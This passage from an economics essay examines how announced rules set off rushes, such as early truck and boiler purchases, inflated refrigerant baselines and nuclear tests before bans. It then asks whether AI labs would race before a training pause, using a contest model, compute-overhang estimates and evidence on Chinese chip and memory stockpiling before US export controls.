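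Landowners have also rushed to build before habitat rules applied. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, studied land around Tucson, Arizona, where the protected animal was a small owl. Development sped up directly after each of several events likely to frighten owners of habitat, and the paper's preferred estimate is that it happened roughly a year earlier overall. Plots inside the habitat lost value when the government published its map, so buyers evidently expected the restrictions to cost them something. Building a year early does limited harm on land that would have been built on anyway, but lasting harm where the rule would have stopped the building.

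In the spring of 1999, North Carolina landowners rushed to drain wetlands before stricter rules proposed by state regulators could take effect. Within a few months, they had drained 15 to 20 times as much as they usually did in a year, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

### German boilers in 2023

In February 2023 the German press obtained a draft law requiring every heating system installed from 2024 to run on at least 65 percent renewable energy, which would have ruled out ordinary gas and oil boilers. The cabinet approved a version on 19 April, parliament passed a softer one in September, and the law took effect on 1 January 2024.

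The evidence on heating systems is a series of sales figures with no comparison group. Total sales in Germany rose from 980,000 in 2022 to 1,308,500 in 2023, then fell to 712,500 in 2024 and 627,000 in 2025, according to *Marktentwicklung Wärmeerzeuger* (2026), a chart by Umweltbundesamt, the country's environment agency. Sales of gas systems rose by 32 percent in 2023 to 790,500, according to ITG Dresden's *THG-Einsparungen durch Wärmeerzeugertausch 2023*. Wehrmann (2024), in *Record sales of new heating systems in Germany led by gas-based units*, reports that sales of oil systems doubled to 112,500 and that the combined market share of gas and oil rose from 66 to 70 percent. Households therefore bought about 250,000 more fossil systems in 2023 than in 2022.

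The law did not cause all of that. Heat pumps, which the law favoured, grew even faster than gas, by 51 percent to 356,000, according to industry figures that the government gave to the Bundestag, the German parliament. The fossil share rose only because sales of wood-burning systems collapsed. Sales also grew faster in the first half of the year than in the second. BDH's *Marktentwicklung* (2023), a statement by the heating manufacturers' federation, put first-half sales at 667,500, up 44 percent, and second-half growth works out at about 24 percent. BDH (2024) attributed the early boom in heat pumps partly to the war in Ukraine and the fear of a gas shortage. It said that in the second half, the argument over the law and future subsidies drove people to replace old oil and gas systems, while heat pump sales fell. Only these second-half replacements look like a rush to escape a rule.

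The slump afterwards suggests that many households had simply bought early. Sales averaged 883,000 a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the average of 917,000 over the three years before. But sales in 2025 were lower than early buying alone would explain, and new home construction had also collapsed.

Many of those who rushed to buy boilers feared a stricter law than the one parliament passed. Contracts signed before 19 April 2023 were fully exempt if the installer finished by 18 October 2024, according to slides by the manufacturer Weishaupt. The law also let owners of existing homes go on installing gas boilers until mid-2026 in large cities and mid-2028 elsewhere, as long as they later burned a rising share of green fuel.

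Whether the rush outweighed the law's benefits depends on what the households would otherwise have done. New boilers burn less fuel than the old ones they replace, and ITG Dresden estimated that the oil systems installed in 2023 save 203,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas a year. Households that would have kept an old boiler for another decade therefore cut their emissions slightly by buying early. Those that would have bought a heat pump in 2025 will instead use gas for perhaps 20 years. The sales figures do not show how many households were in each group.

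### Refrigerants and the years that set the quota

Early purchases of trucks and boilers replace later purchases. Under the Kigali Amendment, producing more refrigerants early could also raise the amount allowed later.

Governments agreed the Kigali Amendment in October 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that warm the planet far more per tonne than carbon dioxide. Each country's limit is a percentage of a baseline, which for China and most other developing countries is average output from 2020 to 2022 plus an allowance for an older family of refrigerants. These countries may produce up to the full baseline from 2024, 90 percent from 2029, 70 percent from 2035, 50 percent from 2040 and 20 percent from 2045.

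A factory that made one extra tonne in 2021 raised its country's baseline by a third of a tonne, which adds up to about five and a half tonnes of extra quota from 2024 to 2044. Individual companies had an even more direct incentive if they expected their government to divide the national quota by past output, as China's did.

Chinese producers built new plants and sold common refrigerants at or below cost during the three baseline years, and prices rose steeply in 2024 once quotas were in force. It is hard to say how much of the output was a response to the expected quotas. Demand for air conditioning was already growing, the pandemic disrupted all three years, and the evidence consists of prices and company behaviour, with no statistical work comparable to that on trucks.

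An inflated baseline mainly delays this rule's effect rather than preventing it. Suppose producers pushed the baseline up by 20 percent (an invented figure) and demand would otherwise have stayed flat. The 2029 limit would then be 108 percent of ordinary output, too high to restrict anyone. The quota would first restrict output in 2035, at 84 percent, and by 2045 it would be 24 percent instead of 20. India, Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states have a later baseline, the average of 2024 to 2026, so their producers have the same incentive to inflate it until the end of 2026.

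### Nuclear tests before a ban

On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union did the same. The American weapons laboratories had ten weeks before the halt, and between 12 September and 30 October they set off 37 devices in Nevada, about five a week. The Soviet Union had declared a halt of its own in March, but it resumed testing on 30 September and continued until 3 November. By the usual count, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 116 devices in 1958, up from 55 in 1957.

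The number of tests they brought forward must be smaller than that gap of 61. American scientists had planned some of the Nevada tests before August. A long Pacific series, which made up a good part of the year's total, had begun in April.

The halt then held for 34 months. At their 1957 pace, the three countries would have exploded about 155 devices in that time, so the pause prevented more tests than the rush could have added. Testing resumed in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and nearly 250 tests took place in 1961 and 1962 combined. The increase may have been partly a rebound from the moratorium, but the arms race was also speeding up for other reasons.

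Later agreements produced smaller rushes. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. The United States tested a string of larger devices in the months before the limit began, the last of them with two weeks left. In June 1995, with negotiators close to a complete ban, President Chirac announced a final series of French tests in the Pacific, after which France would sign. France carried out six tests by the following January, signed the treaty in September 1996 and has not tested since, a benefit that far outweighs the harm from the six tests.

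### When a rule sets off a rush

Four conditions recur in these cases: people can move the action earlier, doing so exempts it from the rule, they have the spare capacity to do it, and they believe the rule will take effect on the announced date.

Most equipment meets the condition that purchases can be brought forward. Haulage companies replace their trucks every few years and can do so a year early. A household can replace a boiler that still works, but it cannot easily bring forward the building of a new house. BDH noted this in 2023, when makers of radiators, underfloor heating and ventilation, who depend on new buildings, had no boom.

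People rush only if acting early also gives them an advantage under the rule. Those who bought trucks early escaped the 2007 standard for the life of the vehicle, because it applied only to new engines. Under the Kigali Amendment, by contrast, producers in the United States, Europe and other rich countries could not raise their baseline, because the baseline years, 2011 to 2013, were over before governments agreed the amendment in 2016.

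Some rules announced long in advance cause no rush in the activity they restrict because there is too little spare capacity to increase it. The power plants under the Acid Rain Program, most of them already running near full capacity, burned no more coal as a group before their cap began. Too little time can also prevent a rush. American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on 25 July 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the treaty took effect on 10 October. None of the three countries tested in the atmosphere between those dates. Preparing a series of tests takes months, and they had just finished the largest one in history. President Kennedy had also promised in June that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests.

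People may act before a rule arrives even if they aren't certain it will come. Some landowners near woodpeckers cut their trees when they faced only a chance of restriction. In the model by Smulders and colleagues, households save more even if they are unsure when the policy will start. People may also act on a mistaken expectation, as German households did when they responded to a draft boiler law that was harsher than the final one.

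All four conditions assume that the rule makes acting later worse for the person who acts, but some rules do not. From 2014 the United States also limited greenhouse gases from heavy trucks. *Will New GHG Emissions Prompt a Pre-Buy?* (Lockridge, 2016) reported a forecast that the next round of these limits would set off another boom in 2019 and 2020, but also that people in the industry thought this time would be different. The older standards had made trucks burn more fuel, while the greenhouse gas limits made them burn less. Fuel is a haulage company's largest expense, so buying early to avoid the new trucks would have meant paying more for diesel.

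## Whether the argument carries over to AI developers

An oil owner has to choose when to sell each barrel, because selling it leaves one fewer to sell later. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, has no such stock, because training one model uses up nothing that the next one needs. Its main input is compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Unlike oil left in the ground, unused chip time cannot be saved for later. The Hotelling rule describes how owners ration something they can save, so it does not apply to chip time.

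A rush doesn't need a scarce stock, though. Haulage companies had none, but they bought trucks early because those built before the 2007 standard never had to meet it. For AI developers to rush in the same way, they must own something that is worth more before a rule than after it and be able to speed up.

### What a developer loses by waiting

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes several ways to slow American developers, the simplest being a pause during which they must spend all their compute on serving customers. It warns that companies might "frontload" data generation by having their models produce training material early and storing it for later. Data keeps fairly well, so a lab that fears a pause would build up a stock of it, whereas an oil owner who fears a tax runs his down.

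A finished but unreleased model loses value faster, because rivals soon have something better. If a rule exempts models that are already on the market, a company gains by releasing early. Another of the AI Futures Project's options would let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that expected this rule would want to finish training its best model soon, so that the nine-month wait would end sooner. Chips also lose value as faster ones replace them, which limits how many are worth hoarding.

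A lead over rivals loses value fastest of all. The research group Epoch AI finds that the median top model keeps first place for about seven weeks. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems also shrank, from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Abiri uses this figure to argue against a view he finds among officials and companies, that a country should drop its safety rules and lock in a lead before norms or treaties erode it. He argues that a lead that disappears within months isn't worth the safety given up for it. That is a strong objection while everyone keeps developing AI, but a rule that stopped everyone could make a short lead last.

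| | Oil owner | AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of using some today | One barrel fewer to sell later | None on what it can train later |
| What keeps if left unused | The barrel | Data and finished models for a while, chip time not at all |
| What an expected rule makes less valuable | Sales after the start date | Training or releasing models after the start date |
| Competitors | Many sellers, who affect him through the price | A few labs, which affect it by overtaking it |
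| Share of the harm that falls on the owner | Almost none | Some, if the danger is a catastrophe that would end the industry |

### A contest before a freeze

A simple contest shows how a freeze could change what a lead is worth. It is only an illustration, and its dollar figures are invented. Two labs compete to have the best model, and the winner earns an extra $100 million for each month it stays in front. Each lab's chance of winning is its share of the two labs' total effort, and effort costs the same per unit however much a lab buys. (Economists call this a Tullock contest.)

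Let the first lab spend *x* and the second *y*, and call the prize V. The first lab expects to gain

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

If one lab spends x and the other spends y, one more dollar raises the first lab's chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)². With a prize worth V, the lab keeps spending until V × y ÷ (x + y)² falls to 1. The second lab reasons the same way, and both spend the same amount. The condition then becomes V ÷ 4x = 1, so each lab spends a quarter of the prize's value.

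The prize is the monthly value of the lead times the number of months it lasts. With no rule, the lead is worth $100 million a month and lasts 1.6 months, so the prize is $160 million and each lab spends $40 million. Suppose the government announces a rule that will halve the monthly value of the lead, perhaps by limiting what companies may sell, and will also stop all training for 12 months. Whoever is ahead on the start date stays ahead for a year, so the prize is 12 × $50 million, or $600 million. Each lab then spends $150 million, 3.75 times as much as before, even though each month in the lead is worth half as much.

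| Announced rule | Value of a month in front ($ million) | Months in front | Prize ($ million) | Each lab spends ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 160 | 40 |
| Halves the value, freezes nothing | 50 | 1.6 | 80 | 20 |
| Halves the value, 3-month freeze | 50 | 3 | 150 | 37.5 |
| Halves the value, 12-month freeze | 50 | 12 | 600 | 150 |
| Cuts the value by nine tenths, 12-month freeze | 10 | 12 | 120 | 30 |

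A rule that makes leadership less profitable but leaves the race running lowers effort, so this example doesn't support the usual worry that any expected restriction will speed up the labs. A freeze can raise effort, but if leadership is worth half as much per month, it does so only if it lasts more than 3.2 months, twice the normal lead. Doubt about the rule weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If the labs think the 12-month freeze has a 50% chance of happening and expect business as usual otherwise, the average prize is $380 million and each lab spends $95 million.

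The freeze also brings effort forward while cutting the total by more than half. With no rule, each lab would spend $40 million on the last contest before the date and another $300 million on the seven and a half contests of the following year. With the freeze, it spends $150 million before the date and nothing on the ranking for the next 12 months. A tax can similarly produce Gerlagh's weak green paradox without the strong one. How reassuring the lower total is depends on the danger. If the worry is that models will advance faster than the research that makes them safe, early effort does more harm than the same effort spread over a year.

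A pause on training would probably fix the ranking less firmly than it does in the contest. A commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that products would go on improving even if nobody trained a better model, because companies would improve the software around the models and the instructions they give them, and customers would get better at using them. A lab in second place could therefore overtake the leader, and the lead would last less than 12 months. If it lasted four months, each lab would spend $50 million, only a quarter more than with no rule.

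### How much faster a lab could go

In the contest, a lab can also buy unlimited effort at a constant price, which is the model's least realistic feature. A lab that already runs every chip it can get, on all the power its sites can draw, can't respond to a larger prize by training more within seven weeks. If several labs try at once, they will mostly bid up the price of chips and engineers, as oil companies in Texas bid up the cost of drilling when they all wanted rigs.

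A lab can still speed up its research by taking compute away from its customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs put half of their compute into research and 5 percent into safety, and customers get the rest. With that division, the period lasts 18 months. Gan assumed the division, and the 18 months is an illustrative judgment by the AI Futures Project. Moving one more percentage point of compute into research brings the end forward by 0.11 months, or about three days. By Gan's formulas, a lab that raised its research share from 50 to 60 percent would finish one month sooner. The gain is small because doubling the compute for research makes progress only about 1.4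 times as fast.

Gan's labs also race for a commercial prize, which in his baseline is half of what they stand to gain at the end. If an expected freeze made that prize 3.75 times as large, his formulas imply that every lab would put 95 percent of its compute into research and serve no customers, and development would take 14.6 months instead of 18. So even a very large rise in the prize shortens development by less than a fifth. The model exaggerates the rush in one respect, because its labs lose nothing by turning customers away, while real labs need the revenue. But it may also understate the rush, because it takes the amount of compute as given, while real labs can try to borrow money and rent more.

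An expected rule can discourage investment in new compute. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million, opens a year from now and then earns $30 million a year for five years, or $150 million in total (invented numbers, ignoring interest). If a rule that starts in two years will halve its earnings, it would earn $30 million in its first year and $60 million over the other four. The total of $90 million is less than the data centre costs, so nobody builds it. This divestment effect, which also cancelled the offshore platform, leaves labs with less compute in the year before the rule starts than they would have had without the rule.

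Whether a pause would halve the earnings depends on its terms. Under the AI Futures Project's simplest option, companies could go on selling access to their existing models, so a data centre would keep its customers. But every lab would be selling at once. Customers get 45 percent of the compute in Gan's scenario, so giving them all of it would more than double the supply and push the price down.

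There is some evidence that rules lead organisations to drop AI projects. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports to list the reasons why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. The legal reasons include the work of complying with AI regulation, fear of liability and a lack of guidance from regulators. The list also includes the cost and availability of compute. However, the review covers organisations of every kind, and a hospital's decision to drop a diagnostic tool is poor evidence of how a company whose whole business is frontier models would respond to rules.

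### Who expects a rush, and who doubts it

The most direct claim that a scheduled pause would speed up the labs comes from a 2026 post on LessWrong, where many people who work on AI safety write. *Pausing AI ASAP is preferable to agreeing to pause at some* argues that agreeing to pause later might be a signal to companies to "borrow hard against future earnings", hire people, add compute as fast as possible and push their models as far as they can before the pause begins. One critic objected that the post gives reasons for only one side and does not try to measure any of them.

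One commenter on the post doubts that labs could behave this way. It might be possible, they write, if each lab were a cohesive body under a few decision-makers, but staff disagree about safety, the public is increasingly hostile to the race, and few engineers would want to lose social standing by pressing on. This is a fair reason to doubt that labs would openly defy a pause. But a lab that finishes its best model a week before a pause is acting legally, as were the North Carolina landowners who cut their pines early, and its engineers may see nothing shameful in meeting a deadline.

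Another commenter argues that nobody can pause immediately, because stopping training runs takes time and work inside each company. A promise to stop "as soon as possible" would tempt everyone to delay, so the commenter prefers a date about two weeks away. That would leave the labs little time to do anything they had not already planned.

Katja Grace, in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, also stresses that pausing AI development takes time, during which AI would keep advancing. Her argument doesn't depend on labs speeding up, because the delay would do the harm she fears even if they continued at their ordinary speed while governments negotiated. One commenter on her post expects governments to agree on a pause that starts two years later, "because that's how these things usually work". Others reply that the American government could tell its own companies to stop within a short time and settle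 the details afterwards. In the contest, the length of notice doesn't change the prize, but it determines whether the labs have time to find the chips and staff to compete for it.

Economists do not seem to have modelled how labs would race before an announced AI pause. In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it throughout, so they cannot speed up before the pause begins. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study related problems, and both include forces that would matter in such a race.

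*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at the same fixed speed and decide only when to stop for good. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and its rival's is worse, but each advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the firms can see each other stop, neither goes further than a firm that always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates the profit from continuing, because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that stands still. On the last day before an announced freeze took effect, a similar belief would be correct, because a lab that advanced then would know its rival could not respond.

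In the same paper, when the danger is high compared with the profit, each firm wants to stop as long as the other does too. Similarly, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, each said in January 2026 that they favoured a pause in which every competitor stopped. Labs that want such a rule have less reason to escape it, though each would presumably still prefer to be ahead when it starts.

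The second paper, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models firms that can choose any development speed from zero to a maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the best model is ahead of it. Depending on how high that risk is, firms either race or keep pace with safety research, and at intermediate risks either outcome is possible. Fudenberg and Koh also show that the threat of an all-out race later can persuade firms to hold back now, because a firm that broke away would set off the race. The expected race then slows development, which is the reverse of the green paradox.

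A law that stopped every firm on a known date would leave little time for a race. That would remove much of the threat of one, so firms might have less reason to hold back before the date. The paper does not consider such a law, so this is only what its logic suggests. However, the paper also assumes that a model ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause. This would give firms a reason not to sprint into one, since they would have to live with the risk until safety research caught up. Pacing is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

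### The jump after a pause

Much of the forum debate about pausing AI, which has run since 2023, concerns what happens during or after a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would suffer during a pause in capabilities work. Its evidence is the period before the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general system to experiment on and spent their time on theory.

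Another objection to a pause is the compute overhang. Chips keep getting better and more plentiful while nobody is allowed to train on them, so progress jumps when the pause ends. This would be a rebound, like the run of postponed drilling after a government lifts a ban. The green paradox concerns a rush before the pause, and either effect could happen without the other.

The overhang can be calculated if compute grows steadily. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that a lab's compute doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. A lab that starts the takeoff period a year late can then match the research effort of a lab that started on time by spending one eighth of its compute on research instead of half. If it still spends half, it starts with four times as much research compute as the on-time lab had, and at first it moves twice as fast. The advantage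 then shrinks, because the late lab reaches each level of capability in fewer months, which gives its compute less time to grow. By the same formulas, it would finish in about 11 months instead of 18, so a year's pause would delay the end of the period by only about five months.

Whether the jump happens depends on how much compute the labs may put into research after the restart. Gan proposes that the lab spend the delay on safety research and then repeat the original path at its original speed, using the spare compute for more safety work. The calculation also assumes that a pause does not slow the growth of compute. The overhang would be smaller if investors cancelled data centres because they expected a pause, and larger if labs hurried to buy chips for the restart.

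Growing compute also affects how long a pause can last, and therefore how valuable it is to be ahead when one begins. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up secretly if the leader stops on the first day of a pause. Two years into the pause, it needs less than six months because it has much more compute. The leader then has less time to notice and respond. Under the costs and payoffs assumed in Gan's example, a voluntary agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months.

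Plan A, another AI Futures Project proposal, would have the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If labs fully believed in a five-year freeze that halved the value of leadership, the prize in the contest would be $3 billion, almost 19 times the ordinary prize. If they expected the freeze to collapse after 19 months, the prize would be under $1 billion, about six times the ordinary one. Labs that doubt a pause will last therefore have less reason to race for first place before it starts, though they have more reason to buy chips for when it ends.

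## Buying chips and securing sites before restrictions start

Companies can stockpile chips, the memory inside them and the machines that make them, though they can't store unused chip time. Export controls are therefore the best place to look for early buying in AI. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and it has tightened its rules several times, often after months of press reports that it was about to do so.

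The 2022 rule stopped Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, from selling its A100 and H100 in China. Nvidia replaced them with the A800 and H800. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), these use practically the same silicon but exchange data with other chips more slowly, which kept them under the limit. The Commerce Department restricted these chips too in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20. The department restricted memory exports in December 2024 and began to require a licence for the H20 in April 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a rule from early 2025 that extended licence requirements to many more countries to reduce smuggling. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

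### Orders and deliveries

In August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Data Center Dynamics (2023). About $1 billion of this, including some 100,000 A800s, was for delivery that year, and $4 billion was for 2024. The companies feared that Washington would ban the A800 next, which it did two months later. Nvidia, however, said that internet companies spend billions a year on data centres and often order many months ahead (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*).

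Deliveries are better evidence than orders. In the quarter that ended on 29 October 2023, Nvidia's sales to customers billed in China came to $4.03 billion, 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, according to a copy of its accounts on CapEdge. Nvidia's worldwide revenue tripled over the same year, so this increase alone doesn't show a rush to buy. China's share of revenue was 22 percent, compared with 21 percent in the previous two quarters and 19 percent a year earlier. If the share had stayed at 21 percent, Nvidia would have sold only about $0.2 billion less there. Chips were scarce everywhere, so Chinese companies may have wanted to buy far more than Nvidia could send them.

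Sales to China then fell by more than half, to about $1.9 billion in the next quarter. Fortune (2024) reported that China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage. The slump in truck sales after the rule was a sign that companies had bought early, but the fall in chip sales is weak evidence of this, because a ban cuts sales whether or not anyone stocked up first. Most of the $4 billion in orders for 2024 had come too late to be filled before the ban.

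Annual sales give a normal year for comparison. These figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025), with the years relabelled to match Nvidia's accounts, which close at the end of January:

| Period | Nvidia's sales to China ($ billion) | Share of its revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year to January 2022 | 7.1 | 26% |
| Year to January 2023 | 5.8 | 21.5% |
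| Year to January 2024 | 10.3 | 17% |
| Year to January 2025 | 17.1 | 13% |
| Nine months to October 2025 | 11.3 | 7.6% |

The orders were even larger before the H20 rule. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, which carries Nikkei Asia's reporting, adds that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had been preparing for a ban since the previous year. They asked for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered ideally by the end of May.

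The government told Nvidia on 9 April that it needed a licence. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before then, and said the rule stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion before the quarter ended on 27 April. Buyers therefore received less than a third of what they had reportedly ordered.

Before the rule, Nvidia was selling about $450 million of H20s a week, a third more than its average weekly sales of all products in China in the year to January 2025, which were about $330 million. That increase alone is not evidence of a rush, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue had grown by 69 percent in a year. The $2.5 billion of sales it had planned for the last 18 days of the quarter, nearly $1 billion a week, looks much more like a rush, although companies often ship more at the end of a quarter. Nvidia was evidently preparing to meet the demand, because it took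 a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply contracts that it no longer needed.

### Seven million stacks of memory

The buyers of memory had more success. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Reuters (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups were stockpiling HBM made by the South Korean company Samsung because they expected American restrictions. One of its sources said that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

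The Commerce Department announced the restriction on 2 December and gave companies until 31 December to comply. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in those four weeks, more than half of the 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers.

Samsung could respond because it had spare memory, having failed to become a supplier to Western makers of AI chips. Nvidia, by contrast, had customers waiting all over the world. It also mattered that Samsung's buyers had a month before the deadline, which Nvidia's customers did not get in April 2025.

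These are estimates, and Patel and colleagues openly argue for tighter controls. A story about a badly timed rule supports their position. Epoch AI similarly estimates more than 10 million stacks, but it takes other figures from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the first estimate, so the two may not be independent.

### How much the stockpile added

Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, used the memory in its Ascend processors. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best chip in 2025. Epoch AI's totals imply that a 910C has about 0.8 times the processing power of an H100, so the whole stockpile was equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so Nvidia would match the stockpile in about three weeks, but Huawei would need almost a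 year and a half at its 2026 rate.

The stock lasted between one and two years. Huawei thought it had enough HBM for a full year's production, according to industry sources quoted in a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as summarised by TrendForce. Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026.

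Besides memory, Huawei needed processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and its Chinese manufacturer was struggling to produce them. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei obtained 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese company TSMC in violation of the export controls. Each 910C chip uses two, so the dies were enough for about 1.45 million chips, close to the number that the memory could support. Buying the memory early was so useful only because Huawei had also got round a different rule.

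Smuggling and early buying are hard to tell apart in other ways too. The think tank suggests that some of the Samsung memory may have reached Huawei through shell companies before the deadline. After the deadline, suppliers sent non-functional chips with HBM attached into China, according to Patel and colleagues, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory. Epoch AI nevertheless tries to separate the sources in its estimate of Huawei's production for 2026:

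| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | Response to the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM left over from 2024, plus some smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | Mostly buying early |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Smuggling |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Building domestic capacity |
| Slower, more ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Redesigning the chip |

The stockpile accounts for at most 29 percent of these chips but nearly 40 percent of their processing power, because the 910C is more powerful than the newer chips counted with it.

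So the rush delayed the rule's effect but did not prevent it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 with unlimited memory. They expected it to make about 300,000 once the foreign memory was gone. That forecast now looks far too low because it left out the ordinary memory, which has half the bandwidth and limits what the chip does well.

Whether a delay of this length matters depends on how much memory China can make when it ends. China's main memory company, CXMT, is expanding quickly, and each month that Huawei could use stored memory gave CXMT another month to expand. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. On that forecast, the stockpile ran out years before Huawei will have a domestic supply of comparable size.

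### Machines that keep producing

Buying chipmaking machines before a deadline has a longer effect than buying memory, because a machine makes chips for years afterwards, while each stack of memory goes into one chip.

The controls also gave buyers more time to stock up on equipment. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have controls of their own. Patel and colleagues say that those governments often adopt matching rules six months later or not at all, and that Chinese companies use the gap to order years' worth of machines. CXMT bought large quantities in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it, which still had not happened by September 2025.

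The most important seller is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. It has never been able to sell those machines to China. The Dutch government published export controls on the next best kind in June 2023. They took effect that September, but existing licences let ASML keep delivering until the end of the year. Its machine sales to China rose from about €2 billion in 2022 (14 percent of its total machine sales) to more than €6 billion in 2023 (29 percent) and about €9 billion in 2024 (41 percent).

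This was probably less of a rush than it appears. ASML said that in earlier years it had delivered fewer than half of the machines its Chinese customers had ordered, and that it caught up when customers elsewhere postponed their orders. Most of the machines were older models that needed no licence at first. If Chinese companies had only moved purchases forward, sales should have fallen sharply afterwards, but in 2025 China still accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales. More likely, Chinese companies were building many new factories, partly because they expected the controls to last.

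The machines increased how many advanced chips China can make. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. But buying more of the older machines doesn't close the gap in quality. Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to have about half the transistor density of TSMC's until the end of the decade.

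### H200s in Hong Kong

Since 2025 China's government has limited chip purchases as much as the US government has. The US resumed licensing Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, but Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had booked no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended that month. Its H20 sales to China were only about $50 million in the following quarter.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200. The licensing rule came in January 2026. Its conditions include testing in the United States and a limit on shipments to China of half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips, so it let few H200s in. By November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had received about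 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so those chips have two thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. They are a kind of stockpile, but nobody in China can use them yet. In mainland China, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if they had large stockpiles of their own.

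On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in foreign data centres. A day later Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. A company that rents chips abroad cannot stockpile them. If it expects to lose access, it can only use them more heavily while it has them, for example by training its next model sooner. *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, in the Indian Express, quotes Tencent's president as saying that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

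Chinese companies have kept ordering whatever chips they may legally buy. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion, The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reported in October 2026. Nvidia reportedly told its partners that they might get 5 to 10 percent of what they had asked for. Buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need, so these orders and the $16 billion of H20 orders in 2025 may both overstate how much Chinese companies wanted.

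### Filing early for a site

A data centre needs planning permission and a connection to the power grid, and a developer can apply for both long before building anything. Applying early costs little, and it helps if a later moratorium exempts projects that have already applied. Developers who expect a moratorium would therefore probably rush to apply.

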